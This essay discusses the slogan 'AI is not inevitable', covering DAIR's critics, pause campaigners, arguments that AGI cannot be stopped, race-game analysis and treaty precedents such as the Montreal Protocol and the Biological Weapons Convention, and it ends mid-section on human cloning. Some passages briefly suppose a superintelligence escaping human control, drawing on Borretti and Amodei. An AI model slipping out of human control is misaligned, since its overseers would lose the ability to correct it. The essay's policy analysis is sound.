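# "AI Is Not Inevitable": The Slogan, the Arguments It Answers and the Precedents It Cites

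## What the slogan means and who uses it

"AI is not inevitable" is a slogan against the idea that advanced artificial intelligence will arrive whatever people do. Two groups use it in different ways. Critics of the technology industry, many of them around the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), use it to argue that people are free to turn down the AI that companies want to sell them. Campaigners for a pause consider the technology dangerous and use the slogan to argue that governments can still stop it. The pause they want is a halt to the development of more powerful general AI, usually until its builders can show that it is safe.

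The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Neither term has an agreed test. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) compares two companies' definitions of AGI. Google's refers to the cognitive abilities of the human brain, while OpenAI's refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet one definition and fail the other, so a forecast that AGI is coming is less definite than it sounds.

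The inevitability claim holds that someone will build advanced AI, or that society will adopt it, whatever anyone decides. It is closely related to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. But a person can accept the claim without being a determinist. Someone who expects AGI because companies and states are competing for it is explaining its arrival by human motives. An opponent would have to show that person how the rivals could be brought to stop, whereas answering a determinist requires an argument from the history of technology.

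Something that is not inevitable may still be very likely, or it may be impossible, so the slogan can express at least three claims. The first, doubt, is that AGI may never come and that talk of its approach is hype. The second, prevention, is that people could build AGI but can also prevent or delay it. The third, refusal, is that a school, hospital or employer need not adopt a particular AI product, whatever happens with AGI. Refusal is compatible with either of the other two, but doubt and prevention are hard to combine, since a treaty against AGI is unnecessary if AGI cannot exist.

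### DAIR and refusal

The slogan's history at DAIR begins with the institute's founding. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, a year after Google ousted her. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), Gebru complained that people had raised AI to a superhuman level and so come to think it "both inevitable and beyond our control". She was criticizing a belief about AI in general, a year before ChatGPT, and made no forecast about AGI. ACS's *New ethical AI institute launches*, a report from the time, describes DAIR as founded on the belief that the widespread *use* of AI is not inevitable.

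DAIR now describes itself as rooted in the belief that "AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable". In the same statement, it accepts that AI can benefit people when those it affects have a say in making it. It refuses AI selectively, committing to "block it when it creates more harm than good".

The institute also turned Gebru's words from the launch into an illustrated booklet, DAIR's *"AI" Is Not Inevitable*. In one drawing, a caped giant with dollar signs in the eyeholes of its mask shouts "AI EVERYTHING OR ELSE!" next to stacks of paper with headlines such as "SUPERINTELLIGENCE SOON". Three tiny figures standing on the Earth reply with a question mark, an exclamation mark and "UM, WHY?" The inverted commas around "AI" in the title add doubt about the technology to the case for refusing it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who often collaborates with the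 institute's staff, calls AI "a marketing term" in a passage that Leach quotes. She argues that the term makes automation sound like an autonomous thinker and so helps companies dodge accountability.

Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, brought the phrase to a wider audience in 2025 while promoting their book *The AI Con*. Marx (2025) interviewed them for *Generative AI Is Not Inevitable*, an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* that *The Nation* carried on 22 May. The title narrows the slogan to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, which was already widely sold by then. According to the episode's page (Tech Won't Save Us, *Generative AI is Not Inevitable*), the conversation covers the harms of these products, how the industry keeps the public invested while companies fail to deliver what they promised, and how people can push back.

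The case for refusing AI does not depend on the products being bad. *Artificial Power*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, warns against accepting the industry's path as inevitable and adds that the warning holds "whether or not the technology even works well". A model that turns out better than expected therefore doesn't weaken this argument, as it would one based on doubts about the technology.

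### The pause campaigners and prevention

Members of PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023, think that more powerful AI systems are coming and may kill enormous numbers of people. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that governments could nonetheless enforce a halt, because training the largest models takes specialised chips that very few companies can make. It supports this argument with a list of earlier treaties on dangerous technologies.

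The journalist Garrison Lovely made the case to general readers in The Guardian on 21 July 2025, in an essay titled *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course*. On his site, Obsolete, he introduces it as an argument about AGI specifically. The essay opens with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that technology happens because it is possible. It then turns to the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a movement that holds that technological progress cannot be stopped and should be sped up. Lovely replies that technology results from deliberate human choices: "No technology is inevitable, not even something as tempting as AGI".

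In November 2025 the slogan became the title of a post, *AI is not inevitable*, that announced a nonprofit called Evitable. Its founder proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an agreement that governments would verify and enforce. The post presents the obstacles as political rather than technical. It is unusually candid about the odds, and its author admits not knowing whether this is the best plan but has not heard a better one.

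*Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the best-known call for a pause, reaches a similar conclusion. Its last chapter, "The choice before us", calls the inevitability of AGI and superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". Aguirre would use hard global limits to hold AI's general capability at about the human level, and keep using AI as a tool for medicine and research. Humanity could later decide to go beyond those limits if it had strong safety guarantees and held a real global discussion.

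Prevention often means delay. Holly Elmore, who left a job in animal welfare to campaign for a pause, wrote in 2023 that humanity would very likely make AGI eventually unless a catastrophe set civilisation back. Taken literally, that comes close to conceding that AGI is inevitable. But it leaves open whether AGI is built in three years or in eighty, and with what safeguards, and a pause is meant to change both.

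### Where the two camps meet and where they part

Both camps say that people make technology and could make it differently, and both accuse the companies of presenting their business plans as inevitable. The Evitable post also accommodates people who doubt AGI. It says supporters need not think superintelligence is "a real thing", as long as they think countries should not back the attempt to build it.

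The offer has not been well received. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited a paper by Gebru, Bender and two colleagues on the dangers of large language models, and the four promptly distanced themselves from it. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* called on regulators to address transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, arguing that the harms come from what people and corporations do with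 automated systems now.

Three years later the tone was worse. The US senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI, whose speakers included the AI researcher David Krueger and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, played clips from it on their podcast and jeered. When Krueger said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years, Bender responded that "it's never gonna happen". Maréchal, a policy researcher, also argued against the comparison with nuclear weapons. Everyone understands that humans decide what happens to a bomb, she said, but talk of superintelligence assigns the agency to an imagined machine instead of the people who build it and profit from it. Bender added that governments make promises about their own conduct in arms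 treaties, but would have to make promises about private companies in an AI treaty.

That last objection is the weaker one, since states routinely sign treaties that oblige them to regulate private firms. Maréchal's is harder to dismiss, although it applies more to careless talk about runaway machines than to the proposal for a pause, which is addressed to people. The hosts also dismissed Krueger's statement that the leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code. Events favour Krueger on this point, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. This does not prove that superintelligence is near, but it makes dismissing the possibility outright riskier than it was in 2021.

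The camps disagree mostly about whether anyone can build superintelligence in the foreseeable future. If nobody can, pause campaigners are giving the companies free publicity and drawing attention away from workers and from people whom faulty systems already harm. If somebody can, the critics are risking other people's lives on a forecast, and the Evitable post argues that it is unreasonable to count on progress stalling. The camps therefore propose different remedies. A halt to training larger models would leave current AI products in use, and a school district's ban on chatbots does not slow the laboratories.

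*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text each from DAIR, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster AI development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It finds determinism in all three, including DAIR's, because each text describes a future that is fixed unless readers adopt the recommended remedy. This stretches the word considerably, since "disaster will follow unless we act" makes the outcome depend on a decision, while the inevitability claim is that no decision matters. The comparison does identify a real similarity in tone, but one text per camp is thin evidence for any broader conclusion.

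### Why they attack the word

Users of the slogan focus on the word "inevitable" because they think believing AI is inevitable helps to make it so. PauseAI calls overconfidence in our powerlessness a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Bender calls the industry's inevitability story "a bid to steal our agency" in a line from the 2025 episode that Humbert quotes in *AI is not inevitable*. Aguirre writes that such stories leave people disempowered and unable to see other paths.

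The simplest way this could work is through resignation. A voter or an official who regards AGI as settled has no reason to oppose it, so nobody restrains the builders, AGI arrives, and the belief looks correct. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes this point about governments, saying the belief gives them an excuse "to sit on their hands". Elmore's own account is a small example. Before 2023 Elmore feared AGI but saw nothing to do about it outside technical research, and changed careers only once a pause looked like something the public and the government might act on.

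The belief can also influence the people building AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the difficulty of long-range technological forecasting, says that those who think AGI is bound to come feel pressure to build it first. The paper concludes that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Investors can also help make the belief come true, since a confident promise attracts the money and talent that make it easier to keep.

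These mechanisms need different responses. Telling citizens that they have a choice may help with resignation, but it does little for an executive who fears a rival. Strong beliefs about AGI also do not always make people passive. The pause groups exist because their founders think AGI may be close. Resignation would come from the further belief that nothing can stop AGI, and company rhetoric tends to present the two beliefs together.

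### What the studies of inevitability talk show

All this is a causal claim, and research on it so far consists mostly of close reading. Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Using thematic analysis, Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them by the understanding of AI they expressed, and presented examples. The three recurring understandings were that AI has tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies build it in the service of American values.

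The witness who most plainly treated AI as inevitable was William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, who told the senators that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle". Leach concedes that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable, but finds the assumption in the choice Altman offered between releasing AI gradually, so that institutions have time to adjust, and building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. That choice left out the option of not building it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the experts' call for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush without law enforcers.

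Leach also notices a tension in the industry's testimony, which describes AI as unstoppable and at the same time as so delicate that strict rules would stunt it. (A company could reply that the rules would stunt it only in America.)

Leach concludes from this material that the logic of inevitability had a "direct impact" on how senators think about regulating AI. The transcripts cannot show that, because they record only what Blumenthal said, not what he thought beforehand or would have thought after different testimony. A politician may also doubt that a pause will happen simply because he knows Congress. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third, so in that instance the order of events does not fit industry influence. The industry's share of the witnesses is also uncertain, because Leach counts ten industry representatives among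 sixteen participants in one place and gives the total as 21 in another.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) examines two essays from the autumn of 2024 by people who produce such talk. One is Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about a thousand words, and the other is *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Barkett argues that both use "teleological naturalization", which means telling history so that AGI appears as its natural next stage and the decisions of particular firms and investors are hidden. Altman's history goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an "Intelligence Age", and he sums up decades of contested research in three words, "deep learning worked". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) had already interpreted Altman's essay in much the same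 way, as a story in which compounding progress culminates in AI.

The reading of Altman is persuasive, though he also says that "human will" is part of the path to the new age, which fits poorly with inevitability. The reading of Amodei is less convincing. It rests mostly on a sentence saying that humanity was already headed, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", toward democracy and the rule of law. Amodei hedges the word "inevitably" and applies it to politics instead of AGI.

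Barkett says the method shows how the essays work as texts but leaves open whether anyone believed them. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who see deterministic assumptions in several governments' AI policies, likewise say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. The studies therefore document a pattern in how executives, witnesses and some senators talk, but none demonstrates an effect on policy. To find one, a researcher would have to compare legislators' positions on a pause before and after they heard the industry's case, or trace a restriction through the drafts of a bill and ask the people involved why it was dropped.

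## The arguments that advanced AI cannot be stopped

The people who call AI inevitable could be right even if they profit from saying so. The fullest recent defence of their claim is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy. It compares humanity to a stream flowing down into a valley. It argues that people can ban some technologies and favour others, but that this will "only delay the inevitable". On this view, the only real choice is whether to hurry the automation of all work or wait for others to start it.

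The essay combines a theory of how inventions come about with a claim about how useful AI will be. Others who argue that advanced AI cannot be stopped rely more on rivalry between states or on physics. Of these arguments, the theory about inventions has the most historical evidence.

### Inventions arrive when their prerequisites exist

Technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have made a telescope, for example, before people learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this order of dependence the "tech tree" and argue that people discover it rather than design it. They conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it decides.

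Their main evidence is that inventors working independently often make the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both worked out how to smelt aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and running a current through the solution. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from Spain's for over 10,000 years, yet it too had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax collectors. The essay applies the same reasoning to AI, estimating that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

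The argument is much older than AI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person, in an article called "Are Inventions Inevitable?". The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. Kelly also compared the order in which 53 prehistoric innovations, catalogued by an archaeologist, arose separately in three regions of the world. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, since people had to master blades before they could make axes, and Kelly admits that the dates are imprecise.

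Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to measure how often separate researchers make the same discovery, which a list of coincidences can't show. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, separate teams had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. Among US patents, formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of applications. Clancy considers 2–3% a plausible rate for scientific papers. If the chance that someone else publishes an abandoned idea stays at 2–3% a year, the idea will more likely than not still be unpublished after twenty years.

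Important ideas are different, because they attract more people. Clancy calculates that if each idea had a 10% chance of being published each year, only 12% would still be unpublished after twenty years. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter looked at about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that 105 involved some kind of parallel effort. In 72 cases, more than one effort succeeded or came close. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge is robust, but that its finer details could have turned out differently.

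AGI is surely one of the technologies that don't depend on any single developer, since many well-funded teams already want it. The evidence partly supports Mechanize's argument. If OpenAI had never existed, somebody else would probably have built something like ChatGPT.

The evidence does not support the strict version of the theory, in which every society reaches the same solutions in the same order. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed carts by hand. A defender of the essay can say that wheels did eventually reach Mexico, but Drago argues that a theory which allows any length of delay is unfalsifiable.

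Simultaneous invention is very weak evidence about whether a deliberate ban would work. Hall and Héroult were both free to work on aluminium. The process did not depend on either man, but a law against it would have hindered both of them, along with anyone who might have taken their place. Instead, the law encouraged inventors like them. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, discusses the theory that inventors hurry because a competitor might get the patent first, and finds support for it in the history of major inventions, though the support is far from uniform. Where the theory holds, inventors arrive together partly because the state rewards the first with a patent, and a state can also penalize the work it wants to prevent.

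Even when many people have the same idea independently, somebody still has to pay to build a machine that uses it. During the Second World War, six teams isolated by secrecy each derived the formula for working out whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Kelly takes this as strong evidence that the formula was inevitable. But only two of the six teams used it in their experiments, and only one of those built a bomb.

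Barnett and colleagues do cite some more relevant cases in which restrictions failed, including Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century and American encryption controls in the 1990s. In both, however, the technology already existed, and a smuggler could carry off the designs or a programmer could post the software online. They are evidence of how hard it is to contain an existing technology, but AGI has not been built.

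### AGI is too useful to give up

Mechanize's founders know that countries have turned technologies down. They reply that this is easy when something else does the job nearly as well. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas, but it has no substitute for a nuclear weapon, and so they call nuclear weapons the "true test" of whether humanity can control technology. Many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread. (They grant that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.)

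They argue that AI should be even harder to resist, because a machine can in principle perform any task, and a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. They also don't expect AI to remain a tool. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls AI a "glittering prize" and writes that even the simplest restrictions are hard to enact because trillions of dollars a year are at stake. He says American policymakers have largely rejected the modest restrictions that Anthropic proposed.

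All this assumes that whoever builds AGI will be able to use it. Borretti (2026) denies that in *On Inevitability*, arguing that a superintelligence might make the economy grow explosively while people lost control of it and had no share in the proceeds. The objection holds even if disaster isn't certain. If an AGI under control would bring humanity a benefit of 100 and one out of control would do a harm of 1,000, building it is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below about 9%. These numbers are invented, but the usefulness of AGI does depend on the chance of losing control, which nobody knows. Even Amodei, who thinks humanity's odds are good, writes that AI systems have proved "unpredictable and difficult to control".

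The objection works better as a reason for governments to stop companies than as a prediction that companies will stop themselves. An executive who puts the risk at 1% will carry on. The company also collects the profits while everyone shares the danger, so its owners can gain from a project that is a bad bet for humanity. AI well short of AGI already makes money, which gives each developer a reason to build more capable systems.

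People can also create substitutes. Drago notes that fossil fuels had no good competitor for a long time, but governments and investors paid for renewable energy until it could compete on cost. He hopes the same can happen with AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. The comparison suggests that subsidies can work, but perhaps not quickly enough, because the shift in energy took decades and AI companies are moving much faster. Solar panels also only had to produce the same electricity more cheaply, while a human with an AI assistant would have to keep outperforming an AI working alone.

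Drago also complains that Mechanize judges which technologies were decisive by whether people developed them, so any technology people gave up counts as not important enough. This is a fair warning about choosing examples in hindsight, but it goes too far as a refutation. One can estimate a technology's advantages before anyone decides whether to develop it, as Barnett and colleagues do for AI.

### If we don't build it, a rival will

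Amodei's essay contains the most influential recent statement of the race argument, which holds that restraint is pointless because a rival will go ahead. He writes that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he says, authoritarian countries would continue. He does not see how anyone could persuade them to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any real means of enforcement.

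A simple game shows why this reasoning is attractive. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The table uses illustrative payoffs, with A's first and B's second in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, so game theorists call it A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and appeals to goodwill do not solve it.

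Changing the payoffs can make holding back the better choice. Suppose other countries impose a penalty of 2 on any country that races, through trade sanctions for example. Racing alone now yields 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 from both holding back. Racing against a racing rival yields 0, which is worse than the 1 from holding back. Holding back is therefore better whatever the rival does. But the penalty has to be credible. In this game the expected penalty must stay above 1, so a penalty of 2 works only if the chance of detection is more than half. Amodei's point about enforcement concerns the size of the penalty and the chance of detection, and governments can change both.

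The payoffs also leave out the danger that worries pause campaigners. If any AGI would ruin everyone, whoever builds it, every cell except mutual restraint becomes 0. Racing then never benefits a country, because it gets 0 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 0 whatever it does if its rival races.

Most people who fear AI are less certain than that. Suppose there is some chance of ruin if either country builds AGI, the chance is the same whether one or both race, and the original payoffs apply otherwise. Once that chance exceeds a quarter, racing against a rival who holds back is worth less than 3, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same. But if the rival is racing, joining in is still slightly better, because the country is exposed to the danger anyway. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both stable, and each country most needs assurance that the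 other will hold back. Inspections might be enough to provide it, without heavy penalties.

Borretti argues that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and that neither side has an interest in destroying itself. He is right about their interests, but he assumes too quickly that they will agree about the risk. One government might put it at 5% and the other at 50%, and in this game the lower estimate favours racing while the higher one favours restraint. Kulveit, another critic of the Mechanize essay, concedes that humanity is not yet a very coordinated agent, but argues that it may be becoming one and that a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose which technologies to develop.

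Amodei's own proposal is also hard to reconcile with the word "untenable". He wants democracies to deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, which he thinks could slow the autocracies for a few years, and to use the lead to build AI more carefully. In a footnote he writes that such export controls "appear to mostly just work". If they do, a few governments can already slow a determined rival by controlling hardware. Controls on the same hardware would be an obvious way to enforce an agreement that restrained the democracies as well. By September 2026 Amodei was publicly calling for a slowdown.

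### Progress as a law of nature

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, goes further than the race argument by appealing to physics. Its founders start from the idea that matter supplied with energy tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use up more energy. They regard life, intelligence and markets as increasingly effective forms of this tendency. They call its present form "technocapital", in which technology creates wealth that pays for more technology, and they think nobody can stop it. Altman expressed similar confidence in 2019, without appealing to physics, when he said that technology happens because it is possible.

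Even if the physical tendency is real, it does not determine which technology gets built or when. A forest uses up energy, and so would a civilisation that ran on fusion power and had outlawed AGI. Thermodynamics permits both, as well as a nuclear war that ends technological progress. Borretti argues similarly that historical trends can be extended to enhanced humans or uploaded minds as easily as to superintelligence. As for Altman's remark, a technology must be possible before anyone can build it, but somebody must also want to build it and be able to pay for it.

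The regularity of AI progress is better evidence that AI cannot be stopped than thermodynamics is. Amodei cites "scaling laws", the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. These laws have held up well, but they describe what happens if someone adds the computing power, and a pause would be a decision not to add it. Amodei also says that continued exponential progress is "not certain".

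Critics often ask why people who believe advanced AI is inevitable campaign for it. Drago observes that Marx thought revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and Mechanize's essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Such efforts are consistent with a belief in inevitability, because a person can try to speed up something that would have happened anyway. But if a few dozen engineers can bring AGI forward, a government can presumably delay it.

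### How much a delay is worth

"Inevitable" sets no time limit, and given enough time almost anything possible will happen. Borretti therefore proposes adding a number of years, so that something is "5-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within five years. He writes that arguing we may as well build superintelligence now because it will come someday is like arguing that we may as well die today because everyone dies eventually.

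Borretti argues that AGI is not bound to arrive within five years, or superintelligence within ten, because so few organisations can advance the frontier. He counts two companies, both in the same city, and says they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. His count is too low, since Google also builds frontier models and Chinese developers are only some months behind. Governments would still have only a handful of companies to supervise, fewer than the scattered inventors of the electric railway.

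Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of someone building AGI in any given year is 20% if nobody has built it already. The chance of going ten years without it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the chance that it arrives within the decade is about 89%. Now suppose an international agreement cuts the yearly chance to 2%.

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Average wait |
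|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 5 years |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 50 years |

With the agreement, AGI will probably not come for decades, instead of being expected within a few years. That delay matters to people alive today, even though the agreement makes little difference in the hundred-year column.

The example favors the agreement in one respect, because it assumes the yearly chance of AGI stays constant. Chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient methods, so a fixed set of restrictions would probably become less effective over time. If the yearly chance started at 2% and doubled every ten years, the chance of AGI arriving within thirty years would be 76%, compared with 45% if the yearly chance stayed at 2%. Governments would have to keep tightening the rules or use the time to learn how to control AGI.

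Barnett and colleagues would count the extra decades as a loss. They expect full automation to bring medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive now, many of whom would die waiting. This is a serious reason to oppose a pause, but it applies only if a pause would work.

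## The bans and moratoria cited as precedents

PauseAI cites seven international agreements and one agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency, as precedents for a pause on AI, and gives the number of member countries for most of them. Membership is a weak test of whether a restriction worked, because a government can sign a treaty and break it in secret, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. It is more useful to ask who wanted each restriction, what they gave up and how violations would have been detected.

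### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes first on the list and has the best record. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, along with other gases that damage the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how the industry fought back, with full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science and a trade magazine suggesting that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

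The industry's united opposition to regulation ended once some companies had alternatives to CFCs to sell. Several American firms brought out CFC-free sprays and advertised against their competitors, and the United States banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont, which had a quarter of the world market for CFCs, identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* explains that DuPont later pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell the substitutes. Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union, all major producers, had opposed controls. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol.

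It is only partly true that substitutes made the CFC ban easy, though campaigners and critics both tend to say so. In 1987 a team of experts estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs. By 2017, Andersen and colleagues write, only about 15% of the old uses had switched to related chemicals. For the rest, users adopted quite different technologies, contained the gases better, or did without.

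The treaty also gave countries that might have stayed out reasons to join. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a country outside the treaty risked losing its suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got more time to comply and, from 1990, money from a dedicated fund. Richer countries had contributed nearly $5.1 billion to it by May 2023. Frank Biermann, a governance researcher quoted in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, says it is still unclear whether the money or the trade restrictions did more.

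PauseAI says that the protocol cut global emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99%. The figure is real, but it measures the phase-out of these substances rather than their emissions. *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, reports a 99% phase-out. The Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012) shows that an earlier figure of 98% referred to consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Emissions fall more slowly because old refrigerators and foam insulation leak for decades. PauseAI adds that the ozone hole is healing and "that's why we no longer hear about it". It is healing, but the Ozone Secretariat reported in November that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, mainly because of unusually strong polar winds. Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level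 around 2066.

Air samples revealed the most serious known breach of the treaty. Members report their own production, and none had reported making new CFC-11, a foam-blowing gas that the treaty had banned worldwide from 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, announced that emissions had risen to about 59,000 tonnes a year, 25% above their average for 2002 to 2012. Follow-up measurements traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. China stepped up its inspections, and global emissions fell by 26% from 2018 to 2019. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* concludes that the world seems to have avoided any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

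The CFC-11 case is usually described as a success, and it was, but a slow one. Emissions began to rise around 2013, about five years before anyone exposed the offenders. Montzka's team estimates that manufacturers put between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of unreported CFC-11 into new products, which will continue to leak it. Even the low figure is more than the whole world emitted in 2019. Members have not closed the gaps in monitoring since then. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at their November 2026 meeting they discussed another mismatch between reported and measured emissions, this time of the greenhouse gas HFC-23, but could not agree on new monitoring stations or further measures against illegal trade.

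The protocol also made exceptions when a restriction hurt people with political influence. American farmers used methyl bromide, a poisonous gas, to sterilise soil, and they obtained exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". These exemptions delayed the phase-out by years, although the gas proved fairly easy to replace.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969. President Nixon's advisers considered the weapons unpredictable and thought that nuclear weapons deterred enemies well enough without them. They also worried that poor countries could use germs as a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States, which had perhaps the most advanced programme, therefore gave up weapons it did not badly want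 and stood to gain if other countries did the same.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. While the convention was coming into force, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug industry. With its military counterpart, it employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

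The members then tried to add a system of verification. They negotiated for six years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. (A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, so inspectors may find nothing conclusive.)

The Chemical Weapons Convention, also on PauseAI's list, does have inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. Despite inspections, Syria, which joined in 2013, kept part of its arsenal and used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. But investigators established within months what had happened, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme had stayed hidden for most of two decades.

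No country today admits to having biological weapons, which suggests that the Biological Weapons Convention strengthened the taboo against them. But the convention is a poor precedent for trusting a rival to keep to a treaty it has signed. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as the best example of governments doing in secret what nearly everyone condemns.

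### Human cloning

PauseAI cites human cloning as evidence that countries can stop a technology without a binding global treaty. The UN's 2005 Declaration on Human Cloning called on governments to prohibit it. About 60 countries have done so at least in part, and nobody has produced a verified human clone.

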